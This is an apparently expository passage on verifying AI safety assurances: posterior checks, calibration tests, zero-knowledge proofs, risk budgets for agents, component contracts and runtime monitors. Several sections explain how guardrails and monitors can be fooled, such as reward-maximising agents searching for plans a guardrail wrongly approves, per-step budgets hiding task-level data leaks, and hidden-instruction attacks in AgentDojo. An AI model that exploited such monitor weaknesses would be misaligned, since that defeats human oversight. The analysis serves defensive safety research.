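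If the list of theories is short, the outsider can check that the posterior follows from the prior and the data by redoing the calculation. She doesn't need the sum over all theories, because it cancels when she compares two of them. Their posterior odds should equal their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. In the original flask table, Stable and Fragile had equal priors, and their posteriors were 0.90 and 0.08, so the data should be 11.25 times as probable under Stable as under Fragile.

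This check cannot reveal a missing theory, because removing Volatile from the list raises the other two posteriors to 0.918 and 0.082 but leaves their ratio at 11.25. The outsider also needs the prior and the data, which for a Scientist AI would cover a large part of human knowledge. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone might design the prior or the data collection so that the exact posterior leads its users towards harm. Their safety result assumes that nobody has done this, so an auditor would have to examine both the prior and the data collection.

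*Simulation-based calibration* tests the network's posteriors on problems with known answers. The tester draws a theory from the prior, uses it to simulate some experiments, and asks the network for the posterior given the results. She repeats this many times, then collects the cases in which the network gave a particular theory a probability of about 10%. If the network's posteriors are exact, that theory should be the one she drew in about 10% of those cases. This holds because drawing a theory and then simulating data produces the same mix of theories and data as drawing the data first and then drawing a theory from the exact posterior.

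The same test works for a quantity such as the temperature at which a flask bursts. The tester draws nine samples from the network's posterior and counts how many lie below the true value. For an exact posterior, every count from 0 to 9 is equally likely. If 0 and 9 come up too often, the network is overconfident.

A network that ignores the data and always repeats the prior also passes the test. With three equally probable theories, it would give Volatile a probability of one third every time, and Volatile would be true a third of the time. The test also provides little evidence about rare theories, since a theory with a prior of one in a million appears about once in a million simulations. Finally, the tester needs a prior to sample from. That is easy for three theories about a flask, but nobody knows how to draw a complete theory of the world at random and simulate the records it would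 leave.

An outsider who can only ask questions can look for contradictions among the answers. Suppose a predictor gives a 10% chance that the flask's seal will fail, a 50% chance of an explosion if it does, and a 1% chance of an explosion overall. The first two figures imply an overall chance of at least 5%, so the three cannot all come from one posterior. Bengio and colleagues' training method penalises such inconsistencies. Answers that pass this test are consistent with each other, but they could still come from the wrong posterior.

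**Matching frequencies.** A *proper scoring rule* is a way of marking forecasts that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports what she really believes. The Brier score is one. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, her expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Only the second term depends on her answer, and it is smallest when p = q. The outsider can apply the rule to a *held-out* test, whose questions the developer has never seen, such as questions about the results of experiments run after the training data ended. A network cannot score well on such a test by remembering answers, and it scores worse if it ignores the evidence. But the outsider cannot tell from a poor result whether the fault lies in the prior, the data or the network, and a good result is evidence only about the kinds of question on the test.

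### Rare catastrophes

All of these frequency checks are weakest where a safety assurance matters most. If a predictor puts the risk of catastrophe from each action at one in a million, the rule of three requires about three million actions with known outcomes to support that estimate. Larger errors take fewer actions to detect, but if the true risk is one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate, a tester still needs about 30,000 actions for a 95% chance of detecting the error, and she would detect it by observing a catastrophe.

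The outsider could test for the more common events that lead up to a catastrophe, such as one seal failing when an explosion requires two to fail. But the same heat may destroy both seals, so, as with separately written programs, she cannot multiply the two failure rates to find how often both fail together.

Good calibration on average can also hide a dangerous error. Suppose a guardrail estimates a 0.1% risk of harm for each of a million actions, and about 1,000 of them cause harm. The guardrail would appear perfectly calibrated even if 999,900 of the actions carried a risk of 0.094% and the remaining 100, all involving one new reaction, carried a risk of 60%. A tester who sorted the actions by reaction would see the problem, but only after the new reaction had caused about 60 explosions.

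Bengio and colleagues agree that average calibration is not enough, and worry in particular about confident falsehoods. The predictor can be highly confident on a question where the exact posterior is not, but they argue that the probability of encountering such a question falls to zero with enough computation. An outsider cannot tell how much computation is enough. The result also gives little assurance against an agent that searches for such questions.

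### Reading the reasons

An outsider can check individual statements as well as frequencies. Bengio and colleagues' system can return the statements that its Explainer component used, with the probability that the predictor gives to each, which they compare to a proof sketch. A chemist might read that the seal has a 98% chance of holding at 200°C and object because she knows that the manufacturer has recalled that batch, which she could not do if she saw only how well the predictor's past estimates had scored.

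However, the statements may leave out the most important reason. The predictor can answer without using any of them, and when it does use them, it averages over a small sample. If it sampled ten theories in proportion to the posteriors in the original flask table, there would be an 82% chance that none of them was Volatile, the theory that accounts for most of the average risk. An explanation also wouldn't include anything that the network cannot express in words.

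Supporters of Scientist AI can fairly reply that a proof needs the same expert reading. Even if the proof is valid, a chemist still has to judge whether the reaction equations behind the certificate are right, and she is as likely to overlook a missing reaction there as in a list of theories.

The proof's one remaining advantage is that its file contains everything the conclusion depends on, except the checker and the match with the real system. If an expert disagrees with an entry in the four-state machine's table, she can change it and run the checker again. With a predictor, she has to add the information to her question and trust the network's new answer. This advantage shrinks as the world model grows. Nobody can read a million lines of machine-written equations as closely as a table of eight numbers, so experts would have to sample them, much as they would sample a predictor's theories.

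### Checking without seeing the weights

Proof-carrying code requires the recipient to have the code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) points out that this conflicts with a supplier's wish to keep the code secret. The same problem arises with a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company may regard them as its most valuable property. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) add that a hospital could expose its patients' records by publishing its model's weights, because weights can leak information about training data.

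A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Zhong and colleagues use one in PANDA, a system that proves a network is *locally robust*, meaning that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. The network's owner publishes a commitment, a piece of data that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The owner then runs CROWN, an existing verifier that computes linear upper and lower bounds on each layer's output, and proves in zero knowledge that the bounds follow from the committed weights.

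PANDA is practical because the slow search for good bounds happens outside the proof. The owner has to prove only that each bound is valid. A straight line lies above an S-shaped curve throughout an interval if it is above the curve at the two ends and at any points where the curve has the same slope as the line. There are at most two such points, so four comparisons are enough. Zhong and colleagues adapted these comparisons so that the proof does not reveal which case applies, since even that would leak something about the weights.

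The largest networks tested classify images and have 2.9 million parameters. With the standard version, proving took just under four minutes and checking took ten seconds. Earlier work on the related property of fairness had handled networks with about 100 parameters. On networks of this width, proving took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as running CROWN openly.

This is impressive progress, but it is a long way from a secret assurance for a large AI system:

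- The proof covers a rounded version of the network. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of the rounding but did not prove that it is harmless.
- It reveals the network's architecture.
- Their experiments used simpler variants of the protocols that are not zero-knowledge. They estimate that the full variants would take only a small constant factor longer.
- The running time grows with the cube of the width of the layers, so a network ten times as wide would take about 1,000 times as long, or nearly three days. It would have roughly 300 million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions.

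Local robustness around one image is also a much narrower property than safety.

Zero-knowledge tools add to the trusted base as well. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a search of four such tools that found 13 bugs. Seven affected soundness, and the search found six of these when a tool accepted false evidence. The developers have fixed all but one of the seven.

Secure hardware can also let an outsider check the assurance. *Attestable Audit* proposes running an auditing program inside a protected processor. The program examines the secret code and publishes only the verdicts, the audit settings and a digest, or short fingerprint, of the code. An outsider can compare this digest with that of the deployed system to confirm that they match. The supplier can also submit a formal proof for the program to check in private. The outsider then has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer, but not the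 supplier.

A developer can sometimes let outsiders check a proof without revealing the network's weights by proving properties of only a small gate around the network. The proof assumes nothing about what the network proposes, so the developer can publish the gate's code and certificate in full and keep the weights secret. An outsider then needs evidence that the gate is installed and that the network cannot bypass it. Comparing digests of the published and installed code could provide part of that evidence.

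Secrecy causes a different problem for probability estimates. An outsider can score a hidden predictor's answers without seeing its weights, and a zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a committed network produced a particular number. But to check that the number is the correct posterior, the outsider would also need the prior and the training records, which a developer may guard as closely as the weights.

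## Whether assurances add up over many actions and components

A proof certificate or a posterior usually gives a risk figure for a single action or run. But a laboratory robot may heat thousands of flasks, and an AI agent may take millions of actions, so a regulator also needs to know the probability that at least one of them causes harm.

### How small risks accumulate

If each of n actions causes harm with probability p, and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one harm is

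1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per action | Number of actions | Probability of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 25 | 0.93 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 0.63 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 million | 0.001 |

When the actions are not independent, the total risk can be higher or lower than this, but it is never below the largest single risk or above the sum of all the risks. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) derives these limits for AI agents that call software tools. A developer can use the upper limit to set a *risk budget*. For example, allowing each action a risk of at most one in a billion keeps the total risk over a million actions within 0.001, however the actions depend on each other.

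Dependence matters a great deal when the uncertainty is epistemic. In the earlier flask example, the average risk of explosion over the Stable, Fragile and Volatile theories was 1.69%. If 100 heatings were independent, each with that risk, the probability of at least one explosion would be 82%. But the same theory is true every time. Under Stable, 100 heatings carry a 9.5% risk, and under Fragile or Volatile an explosion is almost certain. Weighting these by the posteriors gives about 18%. More than half of that comes from the 10% probability that Fragile or Volatile is true.

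### Certificates for a whole run

A certificate can cover a run of any length, which avoids adding up the risk of each step. In the four-state machine, the most dangerous step is from Warning, with a 0.001 chance of harm. The machine takes about 11 steps on average before it stops, so assigning that chance to every step gives a bound of 0.011 per run. The danger scores gave 0.00011, a hundred times lower, because they reflect how rarely the machine is in Warning. A proof that harm is impossible gives a bound of zero, which stays zero over any number of runs.

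The risk still accumulates from run to run. At 0.00011 per run, the probability of at least one harm in 1,000 independent runs is about 10%. To keep the total probability of harm over a million runs within 0.001, the engineer needs a certified bound of one in a billion per run. This requires the chance of moving from Warning to Harm to be below about nine in a billion, and by the rule of three, supporting that figure takes about 330 million harmless visits to Warning. The proof derives the per-run bound from this chance, but the evidence for the chance itself has to come from elsewhere.

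### Contracts between components

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* combines the contracts of separate components, which state what each one guarantees under certain assumptions, into a proof about the whole system. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) discusses the simplest rule for two components, which works like this:

1. The heater keeps the flask below 200°C as long as the vent is open.
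2. The vent is a hole in the wall, so it is always open.
3. Therefore the flask stays below 200°C.

The engineer proves the first two statements separately and never has to consider every combination of heater and vent states. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that computes the contract of a whole system from the contracts of its parts.

The rule fails if each component relies on the other. Suppose the laboratory replaces the hole with a motorised vent, which shuts when the flask overheats to keep fumes in. The vent's contract guarantees that it is open as long as the flask is below 200°C, while the heater's contract assumes an open vent. These contracts alone don't establish that the flask stays cool and the vent stays open.

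A system can be unsafe even when each of its components meets its contract. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines a state as satisfying a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption is false. A flask at 250°C with the vent shut satisfies both contracts, because both assumptions are false. Neither contract rules out the flask passing 200°C just as the vent closes. If that happened, the flask would explode even though both components had met their contracts.

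Circular contracts, in which each component's contract assumes what the other's guarantees, can be sound if there is a delay between assumption and guarantee. Suppose the heater's contract guarantees a cool flask for the next second if the vent has been open until now, and the vent's contract guarantees an open vent for the next second if the flask has been cool until now. If the laboratory starts with a cool flask and an open vent, both guarantees hold for the first second. Both assumptions are then still true, so the guarantees hold for the next second, and so on. *A Hypergraph-based Formalization of Hierarchical Reactive Modules and a Compositional Verification Method* (2024) includes a rule that permits circular contracts, and applies it to two such contracts in a system with a delay module.

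Valid contracts can also fail to keep a system safe when they share a false assumption. Suppose a heater and the interlock that cuts its power both assume that the temperature sensor is accurate. If the sensor sticks at 20°C, the heater keeps heating and the interlock never acts. Both contracts still hold, and so does the combined contract, which guarantees that the flask is safe only if the sensor works. Counting the heater and the interlock as two independent safeguards would be a mistake.

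Some conflicts between components can be found by comparing their contracts. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) calls components incompatible if every possible environment violates the assumption of at least one of them. Two heaters that each assume they can draw 12 amps from a shared circuit are incompatible if the circuit can supply only 15. A tool can detect this, but only if somebody wrote the current into the contracts.

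The failure probabilities of contracts add up in the same way as those of actions. If a safety argument relies on 20 contracts, and each holds with probability 99.9%, they all hold with probability at least 98%.

### Posterior bounds over many actions

The cautious bound in Bengio and colleagues' Proposition 4.5 has two sources of risk, and only one of them accumulates. The proposition covers every time step at once, so the system pays the confidence term δ, the chance that misleading data exclude the true theory, only once. The harm probabilities still add up. If the guardrail never approves an action whose cautious bound is above the release threshold, then over n actions

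P(at least one harm) ≤ δ + n × release threshold.

If a single confidence term δ of 0.001 covers all actions and the release threshold is one in a billion per action, the total risk over a million actions is at most 0.002. If each action needed its own δ, those terms would sum to 1,000, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

Even under the Stable theory, the flask has a one in a thousand chance of exploding, so a threshold this low would make the guardrail far too cautious. Designers would have to either let it refuse most physical actions or accept a larger total risk.

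### Answers that are acceptable separately

The 2026 Scientist AI design applies its release threshold to single answers, but its safety argument concerns the whole deployment. In Remark 5.28, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for single answers does not imply the condition for the deployment, because many locally acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect. Someone has to either check that condition for the particular harm and deployment or assume it.

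The gap can be large. Suppose the background risk of harm is one in 10,000 and the release threshold is 1, so the guardrail allows an answer to raise the log-odds by just under 1. Each such answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7. If the increases add up, ten answers multiply the odds by about 22,000, and the risk reaches 69%. No single answer exceeds the threshold, because the guardrail compares each one with a baseline that the earlier answers have already raised.

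The increases may not simply add up. Suppose one answer lists the ingredients of a toxin and another gives the method. Either alone is nearly useless, so a guardrail that assesses them separately may estimate an increase close to zero for each. The sum of the estimates would also be close to zero, although the two answers together are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that a real deployment requires establishing how the changes from single answers relate to the change over the whole deployment. If that relation is known and the number of answers is limited, designers can divide the total budget among the answers. For example, if the increases simply add up, a total allowance of 1 over 1,000 answers leaves 0.001 for each. The paper leaves several alternatives to future work, such as a budget that resets after each task.

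Researchers have begun to build running risk budgets for AI agents. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), a controller estimates how bad the unlikely worst outcomes of a proposed step could be and compares the estimate with the remaining budget. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the controller returns to the previous state, rules out that action and has the agent propose another. If the two are equal, the controller allows the step and then ends the task.

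It also matters whether a risk budget applies to single steps or to whole tasks. *CORA* (2026) limits the risk that an agent operating a phone carries out a harmful action at a given step. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a limit on steps can conceal harm over a whole task. Suppose 20% of tasks end with the agent emailing private data to an outsider, and each of those tasks takes 20 steps. The average share of harmful steps per task is then 1%, which is within a 5% budget even though one task in five leaks data.

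They propose setting the budget per task. Before each action, a simple program scores its risk, and the agent has to stop if the score is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, developers replay n recorded tasks under each candidate threshold and count the tasks in which harm occurs before the agent stops. They then choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of harmful tasks) / (n + 1) ≤ budget.

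With 492 recorded tasks and a budget of 5%, this permits up to 23 harmful tasks.

Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions are meant to divert an agent from its task, using 984 recorded tasks from each of two small language models. A guard with a per-step budget kept its per-step figure within budget, but in three of the four settings they highlight, it allowed harm in 13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5% of tasks, the same rates as with no guard. The guards with a per-task budget stayed within it on average, but at strict budgets they stopped the agent in nearly every task.

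The guarantee holds on average over random choices of recorded tasks. It assumes that future tasks are of the same kind, and an attacker can make that assumption false. Very low risks also require too many recorded tasks to guarantee in this way. With 492 recorded tasks, the smallest possible risk budget is about 0.2%, and a budget of one in a million would need 999,999 recorded tasks without any harm. The rule of three has the same kind of limit.

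A budget also does not help a guard that has no access to the relevant history. Suppose 20% of tasks end in a harmful email, the budget allows 5%, and the guard cannot distinguish harmful emails from harmless ones. To stay within budget, it has to stop at least three-quarters of both.

### Safeguards that share a mistake

Multiplying failure probabilities is as unreliable for whole assurances as for separately written programs. Suppose a company has a certificate for the heater, a guardrail for the planner and a safety case for the flask, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that all three are wrong. But if all three rely on the same reaction equations, and only those equations could be wrong, the probability is 1%. Even if the shared equations account for only a tenth of each safeguard's 1%, the probability that all three fail is at least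 one in 1,000, a thousand times the product. This is why the two-channel calculation for a planner and a proved gate included a separate probability for common causes.

The same error occurs within a single task when an AI agent uses one unreliable tool repeatedly. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives the example of a tool that removes personal data from files and fails with probability p. Running it twice on the same file does not reduce the risk to p², because the tool will miss the same names the second time.

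Their method, developed mostly at Google DeepMind, computes an upper bound on the probability that an agent's next action will break a policy, without assuming that errors are independent. A monitor calculates the bound before each action and blocks the action if the bound is above a threshold. In one of their examples, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to an outside company. The monitor starts from three probabilities:

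- File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9.
- The redaction fails with probability 0.1.
- File B contains sensitive data with probability 0.2.

The agent's email leaks data if file A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if file B is sensitive. The probability that file A is sensitive and the redaction fails is at most 0.1, the smaller of the two events' separate probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. File B is sensitive with probability 0.2. The probability of a leak is highest when the two routes to a leak never occur together, and is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the three facts were independent, it would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. A monitor that blocked actions with a risk of 30% or more would therefore stop the email only if it allowed for dependence between the facts.

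For longer tasks, Solko-Breslin and colleagues write the policy as rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, and turn the agent's actions into a graph that shows which facts follow from which. The exact answer is the highest probability of a violation under any joint distribution that agrees with the individual probabilities. Computing it takes a linear program with one variable for every combination of true and false facts, or about a billion variables for 30 facts. They therefore track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, and find the maximum by semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method. Every real distribution produces a table of these probabilities that passes their checks, but some tables that pass come from no real distribution, so the maximum can be too high but never too low.

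They tested the method on 197 recorded tasks from Intercode, in which an agent types commands into a terminal, and 377 from ATBench, in which agents use various tools. They compared it with three alternatives. Praline, an earlier program, also allows for dependence between facts but is slower. Independent sampling simulates each task 10,000 times as if the facts were independent. Yes-or-no rules convert each probability to true or false before applying the policy. The table gives the results for Intercode with a threshold of 0.2.

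| Method | Violations blocked | Blocked actions that were violations |
|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97.9% |
| Independent sampling | 60.0% | 100% |
| Yes-or-no rules | 71.6% | 98.6% |

The new method took an average of 0.2 seconds on Intercode and 0.3 on ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 for Praline. On six further tasks about leaks in cryptographic software, it was slower, taking 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.3.

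The 100% in the first column is weaker evidence than it looks because it follows from the theorem. A "violation" here is a task whose exact worst-case risk is above the threshold, whether or not data leaked, and a method that never underestimates the worst case must block all of these. It is more informative that the method blocked almost no other tasks.

The figure for independent sampling also exaggerates how much harm assuming independence does. In this test, the simulation drew each probability at random between its lower and upper limits, which by itself lowers the estimate. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues used the upper limits instead, independent sampling blocked 95.8% of the violations at this threshold and 83.0% at a threshold of 0.5. Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. When all the input files were likely to be sensitive together, only 60.6% of the actions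 that independent sampling blocked were violations, compared with 98.2% for the new method.

The tests used randomly generated probabilities and left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules, because computing the exact answers for comparison would have taken too long. The method also requires a description of what each tool does, which is impractical for agents that write and run their own programs. Its main limitation is that small risks still add up. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the upper bound on the chance that the merged file is sensitive is 100%, because the method allows for the possibility that exactly one of the 100 is always sensitive. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that the bound can reach 100% on long tasks even when every starting probability is tiny. They regard this as unavoidable unless the monitor has information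 about how the facts are related.

### Choosing among many actions

Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot influence when a tool fails. Even without an attacker, an agent that searches through many plans undermines this kind of assumption, to a degree that depends on how it chooses among the plans that pass.

Suppose an agent considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous. The guardrail approves all the safe plans and wrongly approves each dangerous one with probability 1%, independently. On average it approves one dangerous plan and 9,900 safe ones. If the agent picks an approved plan at random, the chance that it is dangerous is about one in 10,000. But if the dangerous plans earn the most reward, as in the exploding bandit, an agent that maximizes reward picks a dangerous plan whenever the guardrail has approved one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰,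 or 63%. The risk is then more than 6,000 times as high, although the guardrail is equally accurate in both cases.

Selection also distorts the figures when the agent is trying to be careful. Suppose it compares 100 actions that each have a true risk of 1% and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Suppose also that the estimates are right on average on a logarithmic scale, with a typical error of about a factor of three in either direction. The lowest of the 100 will usually be about 18 times too low, so the chosen action will appear to have a risk of about 0.06%. The choice itself does no harm, because all the actions are equally risky, but a running risk budget would count the action as 0.06% instead of 1%. By the time the agent had used up a budget of 1%, it would have taken about 18 such actions, with a total risk of about 17%.

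A controller that makes the agent propose another action after each rejection has the same weakness, since each new proposal is another chance for the guardrail to approve a dangerous plan by mistake. Designers can compensate by counting all the plans the guardrail checks, including those it rejects. In the example with 100 dangerous plans, keeping the chance of approving any of them below 1% means reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.01% per plan.

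A bound that holds for every possible action needs no such correction, so an agent cannot get past a perfect gate by searching. The same applies to Proposition 4.5 if the true theory is among those considered and the system calculates the cautious bound exactly. If a neural network approximates the bound, the errors return, and the agent can again search for actions where they occur.

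## Whether a broken world model can be noticed in time

Proof certificates and posteriors can both mislead when the world model is wrong. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and raise an alarm when they disagree. This prevents harm only if the disagreement appears before the harm and the system then has a safe action available.

### Monitors derived from a proof

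*Runtime assumption checking* tests a proof's assumptions while the system runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a monitor for this from the verified model and proves that the monitor is correct. In its water tank example, a controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and sets a flow f, which is positive when the tank is filling. In the model, the level changes by f litres per second. The proof shows that the level never exceeds the maximum m if the controller never chooses a flow above (m − x)/ε.

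An alarm that went off when the level passed m would be useless, because the tank would already have overflowed. Instead, the monitor checks whether the model could have produced the latest step. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the controller runs every two seconds, and the last reading was 9 litres. The monitor makes four checks:

- The flow was between −1 and (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5 litres per second.
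- The time t since the last reading was between 0 and 2 seconds.
- The new level equals 9 + f × t.
- Neither level is below zero.

If the flow was 0.4 and two seconds passed, the level should be 9.8 litres. A reading of 9.9 fails the third check, even though the tank is not yet full. Real readings never match the predicted level exactly, so Mitsch and Platzer also derive monitors that allow stated margins for sensor error, clock drift and uneven flow.

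As long as every step passes, the safety proof applies to the real tank, because the tank has done only what the model allows. If a check fails, the remaining guarantee depends on which check it was. A *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the valves, so a fallback can replace a bad command in time. A *model monitor* checks each step only after it has happened, when the water is already in the tank.

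A *prediction monitor* covers that gap by checking whether the tank would stay within its limit until the next reading even if the real flow differed from the model by a stated amount. If the flow could be 0.05 litres per second higher than modelled, this monitor would allow at most 0.45 instead of 0.5. The guarantee needs a limit on this error. If the real system can depart from the model by any amount, Mitsch and Platzer offer only that the attempt to reduce the damage will start as early as possible.

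A simulated tank had a maximum level of 1 and a reading every two seconds. After four seconds, the controller monitor caught an unsafe command and the fallback drained the tank. An unmodelled inflow of 0.05 per second began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it at the next reading, at 14 seconds. The tank stayed safe because the disturbance was small. If the controller had chosen the highest flow that the model allowed, the level would have reached 1.1 before the monitor detected the inflow.

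The fallback can also depend on the assumption that has just failed. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that a car cannot wait until it is a foot from the car ahead to react, so the monitor has to require enough distance to stop. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second, but 100 metres if ice reduces that to 2. If the monitor detects the ice only when the gap is 40 metres, the fallback cannot stop the car in time.

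Some errors never trigger the alarm. If the tank's sensor always reads two litres too low, every change in level matches the model, and the tank overflows without an alarm. The third check does fail immediately if the sensor sticks at 9 litres while water flows in. The 2018 paper assumes a limit on the size of sensor errors and proves that the monitor is safe for any error within it, but someone still has to justify that limit.

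The checks take little computation. For a ground robot that avoids collisions, the controller monitor is a formula with 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. The formulas assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a tool called VeriPhy that turns the formulas into machine code with a proof that the code is correct.

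### Handing over to a simpler controller

ModelPlex combines its monitors with the *Simplex architecture*. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha described this design in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A complex, unverified controller normally runs the system while a simple, verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the complex one might cause harm. In the version described by *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module switches back once the system is safe and stable. The proved gate described earlier only blocks dangerous steps, whereas Simplex also provides a verified controller to take over.

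The switch to the simple controller has to happen while that controller can still recover. Engineers therefore certify a region of states from which it provably can recover, and the complex controller must stay inside that region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that a loose estimate of the region makes the system needlessly cautious. Their mobile robot recalculates the region as conditions change and chooses among several safe controllers. It stayed safe when they injected faults, and also when a neural network trained to imitate demonstrations was driving.

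### Checking a posterior against the data

Bayes' rule compares theories with each other, so it cannot reveal that all of them are wrong. A *posterior predictive check* can. The statistician George Box argued in 1980 for testing a model by how surprising the real data would be if it were true. In 1996, Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern developed a version for models already fitted to the data. The check works like this:

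1. Draw a theory at random, with probabilities given by the posterior.
2. Use the theory to simulate a data set as large as the real one.
3. Calculate a statistic that would expose a bad fit.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

In the flask example where nobody had listed the Volatile theory, nearly all of the posterior went to Stable, which predicts that 10% of drops will bubble, but the real figure was 15%. After 100 drops, 15 have bubbled, and about 7% of simulated data sets have at least that many, so most analysts would not worry. After 500 drops, 75 have bubbled, and only about three simulated data sets in 10,000 have that many. The check shows that something is missing from the list, but not what.

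The check worked because the missing theory predicted something unusual about harmless events. If Volatile had also predicted that 10% of drops would bubble, the check would have passed however many drops the robot heated, and the estimated risk of explosion would still have been 0.1% instead of 60%. A model's fit to ordinary data is evidence about harm only if the error that hides the harm also worsens that fit.

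The choice of statistic matters too, because the check tests the model on the same data used to fit it. Suppose the robot has no list of theories and estimates the bubbling rate from the drops. If 75 of 500 bubble, the fitted model predicts about 75, so the count looks normal whatever the true rate is. The analyst could instead check whether the bubbling drops come in clusters, but would first have to suspect that they might.

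### Tests that an operator can check at any time

If an operator runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on 20 separate batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when the model is correct. A *test martingale* keeps the false-alarm rate under control when the test is repeated, by treating the test as a series of bets against the model. The monitor starts with £1 and stakes everything on each observation, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the model were right. By Ville's inequality, a monitor betting against a correct model has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, so the operator can check after every observation and raise the alarm at £20. According to *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025), dividing 1 by the current wealth gives a p-value that is valid at any time.

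*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains that the simplest bet is the ratio of an outcome's probability under a rival theory to its probability under the model. Suppose an event has probability 0.01 under the model and 0.02 under the rival. The monitor's wealth doubles when the event happens and is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 when it doesn't. If the model is right, the average factor is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.98/0.99 = 1, so the bet is fair.

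If the truth is 0.02, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

per observation. This is the relative entropy between the two theories. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so it takes about 4.6/0.0039, or 1,200 observations, to reach evidence of 100 to 1. Bengio and colleagues show that the log of the ratio between the true theory's posterior and a rival's grows at the same average rate when observations are independent. A Bayesian system with both theories on its list and equal priors would therefore need about 1,200 observations as well.

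The event happens about 24 times during the delay, and this number hardly depends on how rare the event is. The table shows the average delay for a model that gives an event a probability of one in a million, again for evidence of 100 to 1.

| True probability | Observations | Events in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the model's | 12 million | 24 |
| 10 times | 330,000 | 3 |
| 100 times | 13,000 | 1 |

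Detecting errors in the world model by counting bad events may be acceptable when those events are near misses, but not when they are catastrophes, because the monitor would detect the error only after catastrophes had occurred.

A monitor that has been running for a long time can take even longer to detect a broken model, because it loses money betting against the model while the model is right. If the model in the first example is correct for 10,000 observations and the event rate then doubles, the monitor must first win back its losses, so it needs about 9,100 more observations instead of 1,200. Designers can start a fresh bet at intervals, but each new bet adds its own chance of a false alarm. They can also hold back part of the initial £1 for later bets, which preserves the overall limit on false alarms but leaves less money for each bet.

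### How monitors have performed

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, built test martingales for the kind of model that a proof certificate uses. Their models give a range for each probability, because a model learned from limited data is never exactly right. The monitor should raise an alarm only when a true probability lies outside its range.

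In the running example, an agent moves left or right along a line. According to the model, an intended move succeeds between 65% and 85% of the time. But a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. When the agent tries to move right, the monitor can place a bet that multiplies its money by 1.1 if the agent goes right and by 0.4 if it slips left. Even at the top of the model's range, the average factor is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the monitor would lose money on average if the model were right. With the wind, the money grows about 4.5% per move and goes from £1 to £20 after roughly 67 attempts to move right.

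A monitor that ignored direction could miss the wind entirely, because if the agent goes left and right equally often, it succeeds 75% of the time overall, which is in the middle of the model's range. Kurečka and colleagues show that existing monitors based on scoring rules, which reduce each prediction and outcome to a single score, can miss systematic errors of this type. Their own monitor spreads its money over 300 randomly drawn betting strategies, and they prove that in the long run it detects a mismatch almost as quickly as the best fixed strategy of the same form.

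They tested it on 925 combinations of simulated systems and models, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps each and a 5% limit on false alarms. When the model was right, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every case. The table gives the share of runs in which each monitor missed a wrong model.

| Monitor | Missed |
|---|---|
| Mixture of 300 strategies | 5.0% |
| Scoring rule | 15.8% |
| Separate estimate for each state | 21.5% |

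These percentages cover only runs in which an ideal monitor, given the true probabilities, raised an alarm, so they leave out the errors that were hardest to detect. In the experiments with wind, a version of the mixture that included the agent's position detected errors in nearly twice as many runs as the version without it. Someone had to guess that position would matter, which is easy in a small grid but harder for an AI agent that browses the web, where very many things might matter.

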